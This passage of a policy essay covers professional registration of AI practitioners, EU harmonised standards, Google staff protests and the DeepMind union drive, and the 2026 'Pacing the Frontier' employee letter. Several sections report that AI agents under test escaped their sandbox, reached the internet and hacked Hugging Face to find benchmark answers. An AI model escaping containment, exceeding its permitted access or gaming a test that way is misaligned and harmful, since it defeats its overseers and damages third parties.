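BCS has come to favour compulsory registration. Its case draws on the Post Office scandal, in which the company prosecuted many sub-postmasters for fraud while senior officials knew of severe problems with its accounting software. Some of the accused went to prison. In a later paper, BCS proposed that every technologist in a high-stakes AI role should register and have a clear route for whistleblowing. UKAuthority reports that BCS also wanted chief executives and directors who decide how to resource and use AI to share the accountability. DIGIT reported that Rashik Parmar, then chief executive of BCS, noted that doctors can be struck off a medical register and asked why AI professionals "shouldn't be licenced and registered too".

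This was firmer than the position BCS had taken in its 2023 counter-letter. But a register is weaker than licensing unless the law requires registration or a customer with enough buying power refuses to deal with unregistered people.

BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) proposes that the British government make professional registration a condition of all public-sector technology jobs and of winning public technology contracts. The rule would apply first to lead and senior staff. Registered professionals would keep their skills up to date and follow a code of conduct, and employers could check their standing on BCS's public register. The government could probably impose this without a new statute, and the requirement would bind a contractor once it was in the contract.

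Suppose a British hospital buys a diagnostic tool that a consultancy has built on an American company's general model. Under BCS's plan, the consultant in charge of the project would have to register. The researchers in San Francisco who trained the model probably would not, because the plan mainly covers the people who deliver the contract. If the model had a dangerous flaw, the consultant might notice it and refuse to install the tool, but she would have no say over how the developer trained the next model.

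BCS wants to go further eventually. Its *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community* says that every technologist in a high-stakes role should be a registered professional, including those at private companies that run critical infrastructure. This requirement could cover a frontier developer's staff if Parliament defined high-stakes roles broadly enough, though Parliament would struggle to enforce it on people who work abroad.

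The public seems to support compulsory registration. In a YouGov survey of 2,202 British adults in August 2025, 85 per cent agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a register and follow an independent code, and 82 per cent wanted Chartered or registered status for people in high-impact AI roles. BCS commissioned the survey and would run the register, so it has an interest in the result. Respondents did not have to weigh the cost or the effect on recruitment. Only 21 per cent said registration would make them trust a professional "a lot more". Half thought an independent professional body should be responsible for standards, and 46 per cent chose the government (respondents could pick several answers).

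BCS was still making the case a year later, when Emma Logan, its deputy president, told a conference in Edinburgh on 24 September 2026 that other professions had acquired qualifications, codes and oversight because society learned, "sometimes painfully", what happens without them. She cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for urgency, according to *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026). BCS now leads a consortium for the British government on AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems, which gives it influence over an occupation that is still taking shape. That influence may matter more for frontier AI than BCS's register, because assurance specialists examine a developer's work from outside.

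The comparison with Hugging Face is limited, however, because registration helps most when someone is incompetent or dishonest, or needs support in refusing an order. Some of the most skilled engineers in the field were testing OpenAI's agents when the agents escaped, and registering individuals would not by itself have made the test environment more secure.

### Technical standards that acquire legal force

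Practitioners can also write binding rules indirectly, by drafting a technical standard that a law relies on. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for screening CVs or assessing loan applications, to manage risks and allow for human oversight. It states these duties in general terms and leaves the details to standards.

1. The European Commission asks two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the legal duties into technical specifications.
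2. Their joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, drafts the text, and national standards bodies vote on it.
3. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the text in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.
4. A company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity. Regulators must assume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

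The standard stays voluntary, but a company that ignores it has to prove compliance in some other way. Suppose a standard sets out how to measure the error rate of recruitment software. A company that uses the method can cite the standard if a regulator asks about accuracy. A rival that invents its own method must persuade the regulator that the method is just as good, which is slower and riskier, so most companies will probably follow the standard.

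The committee's drafters therefore decide much of what the law means in practice. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, send the experts, who usually volunteer their time while an employer pays their salary. Large technology companies and consultancies can spare staff for years of meetings more easily than charities or universities can. This leaves the process open to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself. The industry-run standards body proposed in 2026 would face the same danger. But a committee without company engineers might write tests that nobody could carry out. The practitioners on the committee have real influence over a binding rule, though they may be using that influence on their employers' behalf.

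The professional bodies have no vote at the second step. Of the four, only IEEE has a large standards operation, and it has published standards on ethical design and on transparency in autonomous systems. Under EU law, however, only CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI can produce harmonised standards. IEEE's standards can influence the European ones but cannot create a presumption of conformity by themselves.

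Relying on standards also gave the drafters some control over timing. JTC 21 did not finish its work in time for companies to prepare, and the Commission gave this as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. In November 2025 it proposed moving the date for systems such as CV screening from August 2026 to December 2027, as Euronews (2025) reported. The European AI Forum, an industry association, welcomed the extra time to "integrate standards before sanctions take effect". The postponement became law in July 2026. This could worry supporters of regulation even if nobody stalled on purpose, because a company that wants a later deadline has little reason to hurry its experts.

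For frontier models, however, the Act lets developers use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist.

### Asking for law

In October 2025, the ACM's European policy committee called on the EU to amend and add to the AI Act to cover agentic AI, meaning systems that can set or refine plans and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025) summarises the committee's brief, which warns that self-optimising systems could escape human control and recommends that oversight continue while a system is running. Gerhard Schimpf, who co-wrote the brief, said such systems and their risks "are realities".

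The committee asked for binding rules and named the law it wanted to change. Three weeks later, the Commission proposed to delay part of that law. The two proposals dealt with different problems, but the timing suggests the committee had little immediate influence on the EU's priorities.

BCS also recommends requiring AI practitioners to register and subjecting organisations, including the government, to independent audits. It wants British rules to align with international frameworks such as the EU AI Act. The recommendations would raise the competence of the people involved and expose their work to outside checks, but would not limit what a developer may train or release. This makes them closer to the Illinois audit law than to SB 1047.

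### Explanations for the bodies' caution

Computing's professional bodies have been less forceful than the lab employees who backed SB 1047 by name, possibly because their members disagree. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society split over licensing after years of joint work, and Texan software engineers who belonged to the ACM publicly opposed its position. Members agree more easily on demands that place little burden on them. Logan reported that four out of five BCS members wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics, but members who want this may still oppose making it a condition of working in the field.

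Corporate ties are a less convincing explanation. BCS runs a training programme for teachers with Microsoft's education initiative and the consultancy Cognizant, and a vice-president of Guidant, which made implantable medical devices, sat on the ACM's licensing task force. Such ties could make a body reluctant to offend its partners. But BCS proposes compulsory registration, which would raise costs for companies that sell to the government, and the task force's reasons are persuasive whoever wrote them.

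Charity law is an even weaker explanation, because it leaves ample room to endorse a safety bill. All four bodies have charitable status or its American equivalent. American charities may lobby as long as it is not a substantial part of what they do, but they may not support candidates for office. British charities may campaign for changes in the law that further their purposes, but they may not support a political party. The ACM's European committee and BCS have both asked for changes about as significant as a safety bill.

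The main reason is probably that these bodies have no power over who works in the field. If the ACM expelled everyone who helped release a model with unpredictable risks, those people would keep their jobs and the society would lose the members it hoped to influence. The prudent course is therefore to write a demanding code and enforce it lightly. A medical regulator can afford to be stricter because doctors cannot practise once they leave its register. BCS's plan would gain some of that power by relying on the government as an employer and customer, but frontier developers sell mostly to other customers.

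## Google staff, from the Maven petition to the DeepMind union campaign

Computing's professional bodies cannot stop their members from working on a project, but employees can refuse to do the work. Google staff have tried this since 2018, mostly in protest at military contracts. They worry more about governments using AI to kill or spy on people than about AI escaping human control, so their demands only partly overlap with those of the safety letters. But their campaigns provide the longest record of what happens after staff win a promise from an AI company.

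### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, used machine learning to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology under contract. In the spring of 2018, staff wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the contract and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. Around 4,000 employees signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned.

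On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later Pichai published the company's AI Principles, which committed Google not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The commitment was narrower than the one staff had asked for, because it left Google free to work with armed forces on tasks such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

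The protest very probably caused the withdrawal. No law or court required Google to withdraw, and the company had shown no sign of wanting to before its staff objected. But employees who withhold their labour can only keep their own company out of a project, and the customer can still hire another. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and Maven has reportedly helped to select targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

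Staff had also asked Google to police itself, so what they won was a voluntary commitment.

### How long the promise lasted

Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website on 4 February 2025, nearly six years and eight months after publishing it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google now says that the benefits of its work must outweigh the potential risks and costs, and that it weighs these when contracting with governments, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*.

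Under the old pledge, an engineer could object that a project was on a forbidden list, but under the new principle she has to convince her managers that they have misjudged its risks and benefits.

While the pledge was in force, Google itself decided what it covered. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI tools under Project Nimbus. Google could argue that a general cloud service is not a weapon, and no outsider had the authority to rule on the question. When American employees staged sit-ins over Nimbus in 2024, Google fired them.

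Google probably dropped the promise because keeping it would have meant giving up more revenue than before. The company reportedly valued its part of Maven at about $9 million in 2018, a trivial sum for Google. By 2025 governments wanted general-purpose models for a wide range of military work, and competitors were willing to sell them. DeepMind's staff had already seen an earlier promise end. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained an assurance that nobody would use its technology for military purposes or surveillance.

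### The letters of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking the leaders of both companies to put aside their rivalry and hold to the same limits. Nearly 1,000 employees had signed by March, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*.

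The letter's title refers to the signatories' suspicion that the Pentagon was telling each company the others were about to give in. If the companies were in the Stag Hunt described earlier, employees of both were well placed to provide some of the confidence each company needed to show restraint, though they could not make commitments on their managers' behalf. If the companies were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even a promise from the managers would not have lasted.

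Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that by early May Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to terms of this kind. Anthropic still refused. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. A company that refused alone therefore risked losing customers who supplied the military, as well as the contract itself.

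Google staff protested again in April, when more than 600 signed a letter opposing military use of the company's AI for classified work. Google still signed a deal that lets the Pentagon run Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Critics cited by Mint say the agreement contains few enforceable limits. Because the work is secret, most employees will never find out how the military uses the models, so they cannot protest against a particular use as they did in 2018.

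The 2026 letter had far fewer signatures than the Maven petition, although Google's workforce had roughly doubled. The 2024 dismissals may have deterred some people from signing. Others may have concluded that petitions no longer worked, or agreed with the company.

Staff who oppose military contracts are also less likely to get a law than staff who fear an accident, because the government that would have to write it is the customer. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for military or national security purposes. DeepMind employees in London turned to a union instead.

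### From redundancies to research strikes

Unions were organising at Google's British offices before military work became their main cause there. During the 2023 redundancies, staff formed a committee with help from two unions, Unite and the technology branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU). CWU's *Google Workers* credits the committee with making Google follow the legal minimum for mass redundancies. The unions then sought recognition across Google UK, which would have required the company to bargain with them. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked only for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. The case reached the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides recognition disputes, which published documents on it in November 2025. Google UK still had no recognised union in May 2026.

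Sofia Liguori, the research engineer whose resignation exposed DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement clause, had used machine learning to route electricity more efficiently. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she learned of Project Nimbus when Google fired the American protesters, and that a departing colleague later introduced her to the union organisers. In February 2026 she helped arrange a demonstration outside the London office, where one banner read "No AI in the kill chain". The day after Google announced the classified contract, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She later concluded that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

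In early May 2026 the CWU's members at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. The CWU and Unite then wrote to Google asking it to recognise them jointly for the London staff. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". Both statements can be true, because only people who had already joined the CWU took part. For the same reason, the result does not measure support among their colleagues.

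The campaign has four main demands:

1. Google should stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI.
2. It should restore the abandoned pledge on weapons and surveillance.
3. It should create an independent body to oversee ethics.
4. Individual employees should be able to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project.

Some DeepMind staff were also considering "research strikes", in which they would keep working but avoid anything likely to substantially improve core products such as Gemini. This would put pressure on Google where it competes hardest, and managers might struggle to prove that a researcher was holding back ideas.

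Google rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered to keep talking through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, as CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports. The talks failed. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, quotes the CWU's John Chadfield as saying that managers left the matter to personnel staff, who treated it as a "box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to staff both for and against a union. On 12 November the unions applied to the CAC.

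Google was more accommodating to another union, Prospect. Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that Google agreed in early November to let Prospect speak to its employees across Britain. An access agreement lets a union recruit but does not require the company to bargain with it.

### How statutory recognition works

Statutory recognition is the British procedure by which a union can compel an employer to bargain. It has six steps.

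1. The union asks the employer in writing for recognition. The employer has 10 working days to accept, refuse or offer to negotiate. An offer opens a further 20 working days for talks, which the two sides can extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).
2. If there is no agreement, the union applies to the CAC.
3. The CAC decides whether to accept the application. At least 10 per cent of the workers concerned must belong to the union. The employer can raise objections, and Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Part 1 Employer Response* (2026), the form it fills in, invites it to argue that two unions applying together would not cooperate.
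4. The union and the employer try to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of workers for whom the union would negotiate. If they cannot, the CAC decides.
5. The workers in the unit vote. If most of them are already union members, the CAC can declare the union recognised without a ballot, though it may still order one, for example if it thinks a vote would be good for industrial relations.
6. If the union wins, the two sides agree on how they will bargain. If they fail, the CAC sets a procedure, and a court can order the employer to follow it.

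Most recognition disputes end without a ballot. The Central Arbitration Committee received 76 applications for union recognition in the year to March 2026, up from 63 the year before, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). It held only 11 ballots and recognised unions without one in 16 cases. Employers and unions reached voluntary agreements in 19 cases.

The fourth step can decide the outcome, because a union may have majority support in one department but not across the whole company. The unions have applied to represent DeepMind staff in product-focused roles. Google could argue that a different group would better fit how it manages the business. In 2025–26 the CAC had to decide the bargaining unit in 13 cases and accepted the union's proposal in nine.

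Employers could once block a union's application for recognition by signing an agreement with a staff association that depended on them. Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, the CAC can still accept an independent union's application if the employer signs such an agreement after the union has properly requested recognition.

### The ballot under the old and new rules

The 2025 Act also made recognition easier to win. Before 6 April 2026, a union had to persuade the CAC at the third step that most of the workers were likely to support it, usually with a petition. It then needed a majority of the votes cast in the ballot and the support of at least 40 per cent of everyone in the unit. The CAC's notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) confirms that Parliament removed the test of likely support and the 40 per cent rule. The union now needs only more "yes" votes than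 "no" votes.

In a unit of 1,200 people, the unions need 120 members to have their application accepted. Under the old rules, they would also have had to show that at least 601 people were likely to want recognition, and then win at least 480 "yes" votes (40 per cent of the unit) in the ballot. The table shows how many "yes" votes they would need.

| Turnout | Votes cast | Needed under the old rules | Needed now |
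|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 360 | 480, so the unions could not win | 181 |
| 40% | 480 | 480, or every vote cast | 241 |
| 50% | 600 | 480 | 301 |
| 80% | 960 | 481 | 481 |
| 93% | 1,116 | 559 | 559 |

The change matters only if turnout is below 80 per cent. Under the old rules, not voting had much the same effect as voting "no", so an employer could benefit from low turnout. Now, if half of the 1,200-person unit votes, 301 people can win recognition for everyone. Google could reasonably say that a quarter of the staff had decided for the rest, and a union with so little active support would be in a weak position to threaten a strike. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, an article sympathetic to the campaign, reports that the organisers hope more than half of the office will vote.

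A committed minority can also lose when turnout is high. GamesRadar+'s *Following GTA 6 release, Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal* reports that staff at the video games company Rockstar rejected union recognition in November 2026 by 1,163 votes to 381, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent. The unions at DeepMind may have more support, but the 98 per cent vote among CWU members is poor evidence of it.

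### Where the application stands

Bot Mutiny gives the size of the bargaining unit as roughly 1,000 people for the application of 12 November, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. The CWU describes a drive among "over 1,000" workers at DeepMind's London offices, which fits both figures. The CAC does not appear to have published anything that settles the number. In a unit of 1,000, the old 40 per cent threshold would have been 400 votes, while the unions would now need 251 if half the unit voted.

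There is no result yet, and the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) had probably not ordered a ballot by the start of December. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that DeepMind's staff would vote "soon", but the unions had applied only 19 days earlier, and the CAC must normally accept an application and settle the bargaining unit before it arranges a vote. Acceptance alone took 29 days in the CAC's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) on security and reception staff employed by OCS Group. It took 11 weeks in the CAC's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) on staff at four practices in north-east Scotland, where two unions had applied jointly, as at DeepMind. If Google contests the bargaining unit, a vote could be months away.

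The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge. More than a year later, the Central Arbitration Committee declared in its *Recognition Decision* (2026) that the union was not entitled to recognition.

Two further changes in the law, which the CAC expected to take effect later in 2026, would help the DeepMind unions if they are in force in time. One fixes the size of the bargaining unit on the day the application arrives, so that an employer cannot dilute the union's support by adding staff. The other gives the union physical access to the workers as soon as the CAC accepts its application, rather than at the ballot stage.

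### Why the law covers only pay, hours and holidays

Even if the unions win recognition, Google will not have to negotiate over any of the four demands. The statute limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add other subjects. Parliament created the recognition procedure in 1999 as a last resort for workers whose employer refused to deal with a union at all. It required employers to negotiate over basic terms of employment but left them in control of business strategy and corporate governance, including what they make and whom they sell it to.

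The unions know this, and formally asked Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's managers now cite the same limit to staff who want a say over contracts. They are right that the law cannot force them to go further, but Google could do so voluntarily, and many British employers negotiate with unions over far more than the legal minimum.

Even when bargaining is compulsory, a court can make an employer follow the procedure for meeting the union and answering its claims, but it cannot make the employer accept any of them.

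Suppose that Google nevertheless agreed to all four demands. The table shows how far anyone could hold it to them.

| Demand | Who could enforce it once Google had agreed |
|---|---|
| No use by the Israeli or US military | The unions, but only if the agreement stated that it was legally binding |
| The 2018 pledge restored | The unions, on the same condition |
| An independent ethics body | The unions, on the same condition, though its effect would depend on its powers |
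| A right to refuse work | Each employee, if the right became part of her contract |

British courts presume that a collective agreement is not legally enforceable unless it is in writing and states that the parties intend it to be. Most agreements contain no such statement. Without one, a restored pledge would again be a voluntary commitment, although Google would have to break an agreement with a union to abandon it, which would be more awkward than removing the pledge from a website.

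Terms that concern individual employees are different, because they can pass from the collective agreement into each employee's contract. The right to refuse is therefore the demand most likely to become a binding rule. Suppose a DeepMind engineer is told to adapt Gemini to choose targets for drones. If her contract let her refuse and Google dismissed her for doing so, she could sue. But Google could give the task to a willing colleague, or to a team in California whose contracts had no such clause, so her refusal would change the product only if many others refused too or if few people had her skills.

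The ethics body could do more, because it could examine a whole project, including the parts no single engineer sees. Its value would depend on details the campaign has not settled in public. It would be a strong check if it could block contracts and Google could not dismiss its members. If it could only advise, managers would be as free as they are under the current principles.

British law also would not require Google to discuss more conventional safety demands from DeepMind's staff, such as three months of testing before each release or access to unreleased models for outside evaluators. The unions could still bargain for these, for example by accepting a smaller pay rise in return for a testing rule. Well-paid researchers may be more willing than most workers to make that trade.

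### Google's case, and what staff can threaten

Google says it values direct dialogue with employees and believes AI should not be used without appropriate human oversight. It also rejects the premise that its technology is being used to harm civilians. One DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that managers had repeatedly described the military's use of the technology as administrative. The employee objected that administrative work could still make killing cheaper and faster.

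A better argument for Google is that elected governments should decide how their armed forces use technology, within the law, and that neither a company nor its staff has a mandate to overrule them. But "any lawful purpose" excludes only what the law prohibits, and there is little law specific to military AI. Staff also don't need a mandate to decide what they are willing to build themselves.

The employees' best hope of winning more than the law requires is that Google cannot easily replace them. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries about losing people and has had no layoffs for years. Publicity has already had some effect. Google earlier made concessions on the non-disparagement clause and is now considering changes to existing contracts, though these concern employees' speech and would not limit what the company may sell.

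A strike would put more pressure on Google. Staff do not need a recognised union to hold one, but they need a separate postal ballot, and the law protects them only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters such as pay, duties or the allocation of work. A strike for the right to refuse military projects might qualify, but one to make Google cancel its contract with Israel probably would not, because a court could find that the dispute was about politics or business strategy. The CWU and Unite would then risk a court order to call off the strike.

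## The 2026 employee letter "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment, reached a machine with internet access and concluded that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the benchmark's solutions. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. A week later more than a thousand employees of OpenAI and its competitors published a joint letter to the US government.

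### A single request

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) ask the US government to "support an international effort" to build technical and institutional tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They ask nothing of their employers, unlike the DeepMind unions, which want Google to give up contracts it values. The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow down together.

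A government could grant this request for support without leading the effort, spending heavily on it or passing a law. The signatories do not describe the tools, say who would decide when to use them, name an agency or set a deadline. Washington could arguably comply by paying for research into how one country might check another's training runs.

The signatories write only that society "may need the option to buy time", and they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Some of the press coverage missed this. Gold, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, while Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, correctly described a request for the means to slow it later.

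Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter. Encode had sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, so it knew how to ask for specific duties and penalties, and the letter's vague wording was probably deliberate.

### Who signed

Stan's early count was 1,134 signatures, and the total later reached 1,386. That is more than ten times the number who signed in support of SB 1047 in 2024, when former employees could also sign. Staff at Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines signed alongside staff at the three leading laboratories, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

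Support varied widely between companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a comparison of the first evening's signatures with each company's staff count on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic had about a fifth of the three companies' combined staff but supplied half of their signatures. The staff counts presumably include people in sales and administration, so the share among researchers may be higher. Mowshowitz also noted xAI's conspicuous absence.

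An unusual number of senior people signed, including Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Sam Altman is not among the first 20 people the organisers list.

Some signatories had already supported stronger measures. Pachocki had backed the Red Lines call for enforceable international prohibitions, and Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, had backed SB 1047. The letter is therefore a poor guide to the strongest measures they would accept.

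### What the signatories disagree about

The organisers published 76 personal comments, in which signatories of the same sentence give very different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes that the world is in a "deadly race" towards AI that rapidly improves itself, and that humanity must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather governments have a plan than panic in a crisis.

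They also disagree about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, considers US government support essential to the freedom and prosperity of other countries. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they do not become excessive.

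Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, comes closest to a position that all the signatories could share. He does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but he thinks it would be negligent not to plan for one. The signatories can therefore agree to develop the tools for a slowdown while disagreeing about whether anyone should use them. If the government built those tools, Gao would probably want to use them long before Sawyer would.

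### Employers on the same side

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement, published the month before, pointed to the same need. Neither company promised in its endorsement to slow down or to accept a particular law. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply to CNN.

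This is unusual for an employee letter, because employees normally sign letters to change decisions their managers control, and Amodei can change many of Anthropic's decisions himself. His staff also risked little by joining him. In 2024, 37 signatories of the SB 1047 statement contradicted their current employers, which was evidence of conviction. An Anthropic engineer who signed in 2026 was agreeing with her chief executive, and may have signed partly for that reason.

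Staff at Google and Meta had less protection because their companies had not endorsed the letter, although some of their executives had signed it. Most of the other signatories were also ordinary employees acting in a personal capacity. The letter is employee advocacy in that sense, but it is better described as a joint appeal by staff and management. It provides almost no evidence that employees changed their employers' positions, because Anthropic held much the same view before its staff signed.

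Management's support could still make a law more likely. The state laws passed after large developers had accepted their terms, and an official who reads the July letter can side with a company's researchers without opposing the company.

### Common knowledge or a weak demand

Schulman signed because he thought the letter would create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Before July, a researcher at OpenAI might have guessed that people at Anthropic shared her fears about automated research, without knowing whether they had guessed the same about her. A public list of names removes some of that doubt for everyone at once.

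The doubt matters in the Stag Hunt described earlier, in which a company restrains itself only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. The rival makes the same calculation, so each company's confidence depends on what it thinks the other believes. A chief executive can order a slowdown, so his signature is more useful here than an engineer's. It makes the letter a stronger signal between companies, though less effective as pressure from employees.

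The letter shows only that its signatories want the option of slowing down. Someone who signed for Sawyer's reasons could consistently oppose every later slowdown.

Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, attributes its wide appeal to careful drafting. The organisers separated preparation from action, avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the worst dangers. He thinks they asked for about as much as they could without losing important signatories. A critic could argue from the same facts that they won wide support by leaving out everything that would have divided the signatories.

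The jump from about 120 signatures for a detailed bill to 1,386 for a general request is consistent with that criticism but doesn't prove it, because the companies had also grown, two employers had endorsed the letter, and a serious attack had just taken place.

Building the tools could still be a substantial achievement. If evaluators inside company B can show company A that B is holding back, then with the Stag Hunt's payoffs A gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing, so it holds back too and no fine is necessary. But if racing alone is worth 5, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A will race even when it can see that B is holding back, unless B can notice and respond before A gains much. Better monitoring would then also need a penalty, which the signatories did not request.

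The letter was a reasonable first step for signatories who could not agree on the next one. Its main weakness is that it gives no way to tell whether the government has done what they asked.

### What followed

The table sets out the main developments up to the start of December 2026.

| Development | Binding? | Connection to the letter | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Would be if passed | None, since it came five days earlier | Still in committee on 26 November |
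| Amodei's essay, 12 September | No | Adopts the letter's phrase and links to it | Anthropic has begun the first of three steps |
| Anthropic's pledge on evaluators | No | Indirect, through the essay | Largely kept |
| OpenAI's pledge on evaluators | No | Indirect, as a reply to the essay | Only partly kept |
| Trump's refusal of guardrails, September | No | Followed the essay | No federal slowdown |
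| US-China hotline and dialogue, September | No duty to slow down | Resembles the international effort requested | Too early to judge |
| White House Accord, 29 September | No | Amodei compares it to his own proposal | OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in evaluators |

The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) links to the letter's website when he introduces his plan, but he gives two other reasons for his change of mind, neither of which depended on the letter. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had set them.

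Other executives were moving in this direction by July. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had recently proposed an international standards body, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. On the day the letter came out, Altman said in a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, and linked the question to the attack. The letter may have made it easier for executives to say such things. Its clearest influence was on vocabulary, as "pacing" soon became the usual word for a slowdown short of a pause.

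### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further than the letter he had signed, arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though without halting training. He had seen little sense in the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, so researchers could learn a great deal from them in an extra year or two. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

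His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

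Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier developers, a binding rule that the employees had not asked for. Because legislation takes time, Amodei also wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk also supported the idea of pacing, but he doubted that research would slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That might reduce misuse, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal test.

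In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. Slowing every company equally could preserve the leader's advantage. His objection applies less to the first step, which exposes Anthropic to scrutiny before its rivals have to accept any.

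### Have the companies kept their promises?

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators, but that METR has the deepest access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results, whereas METR does not.

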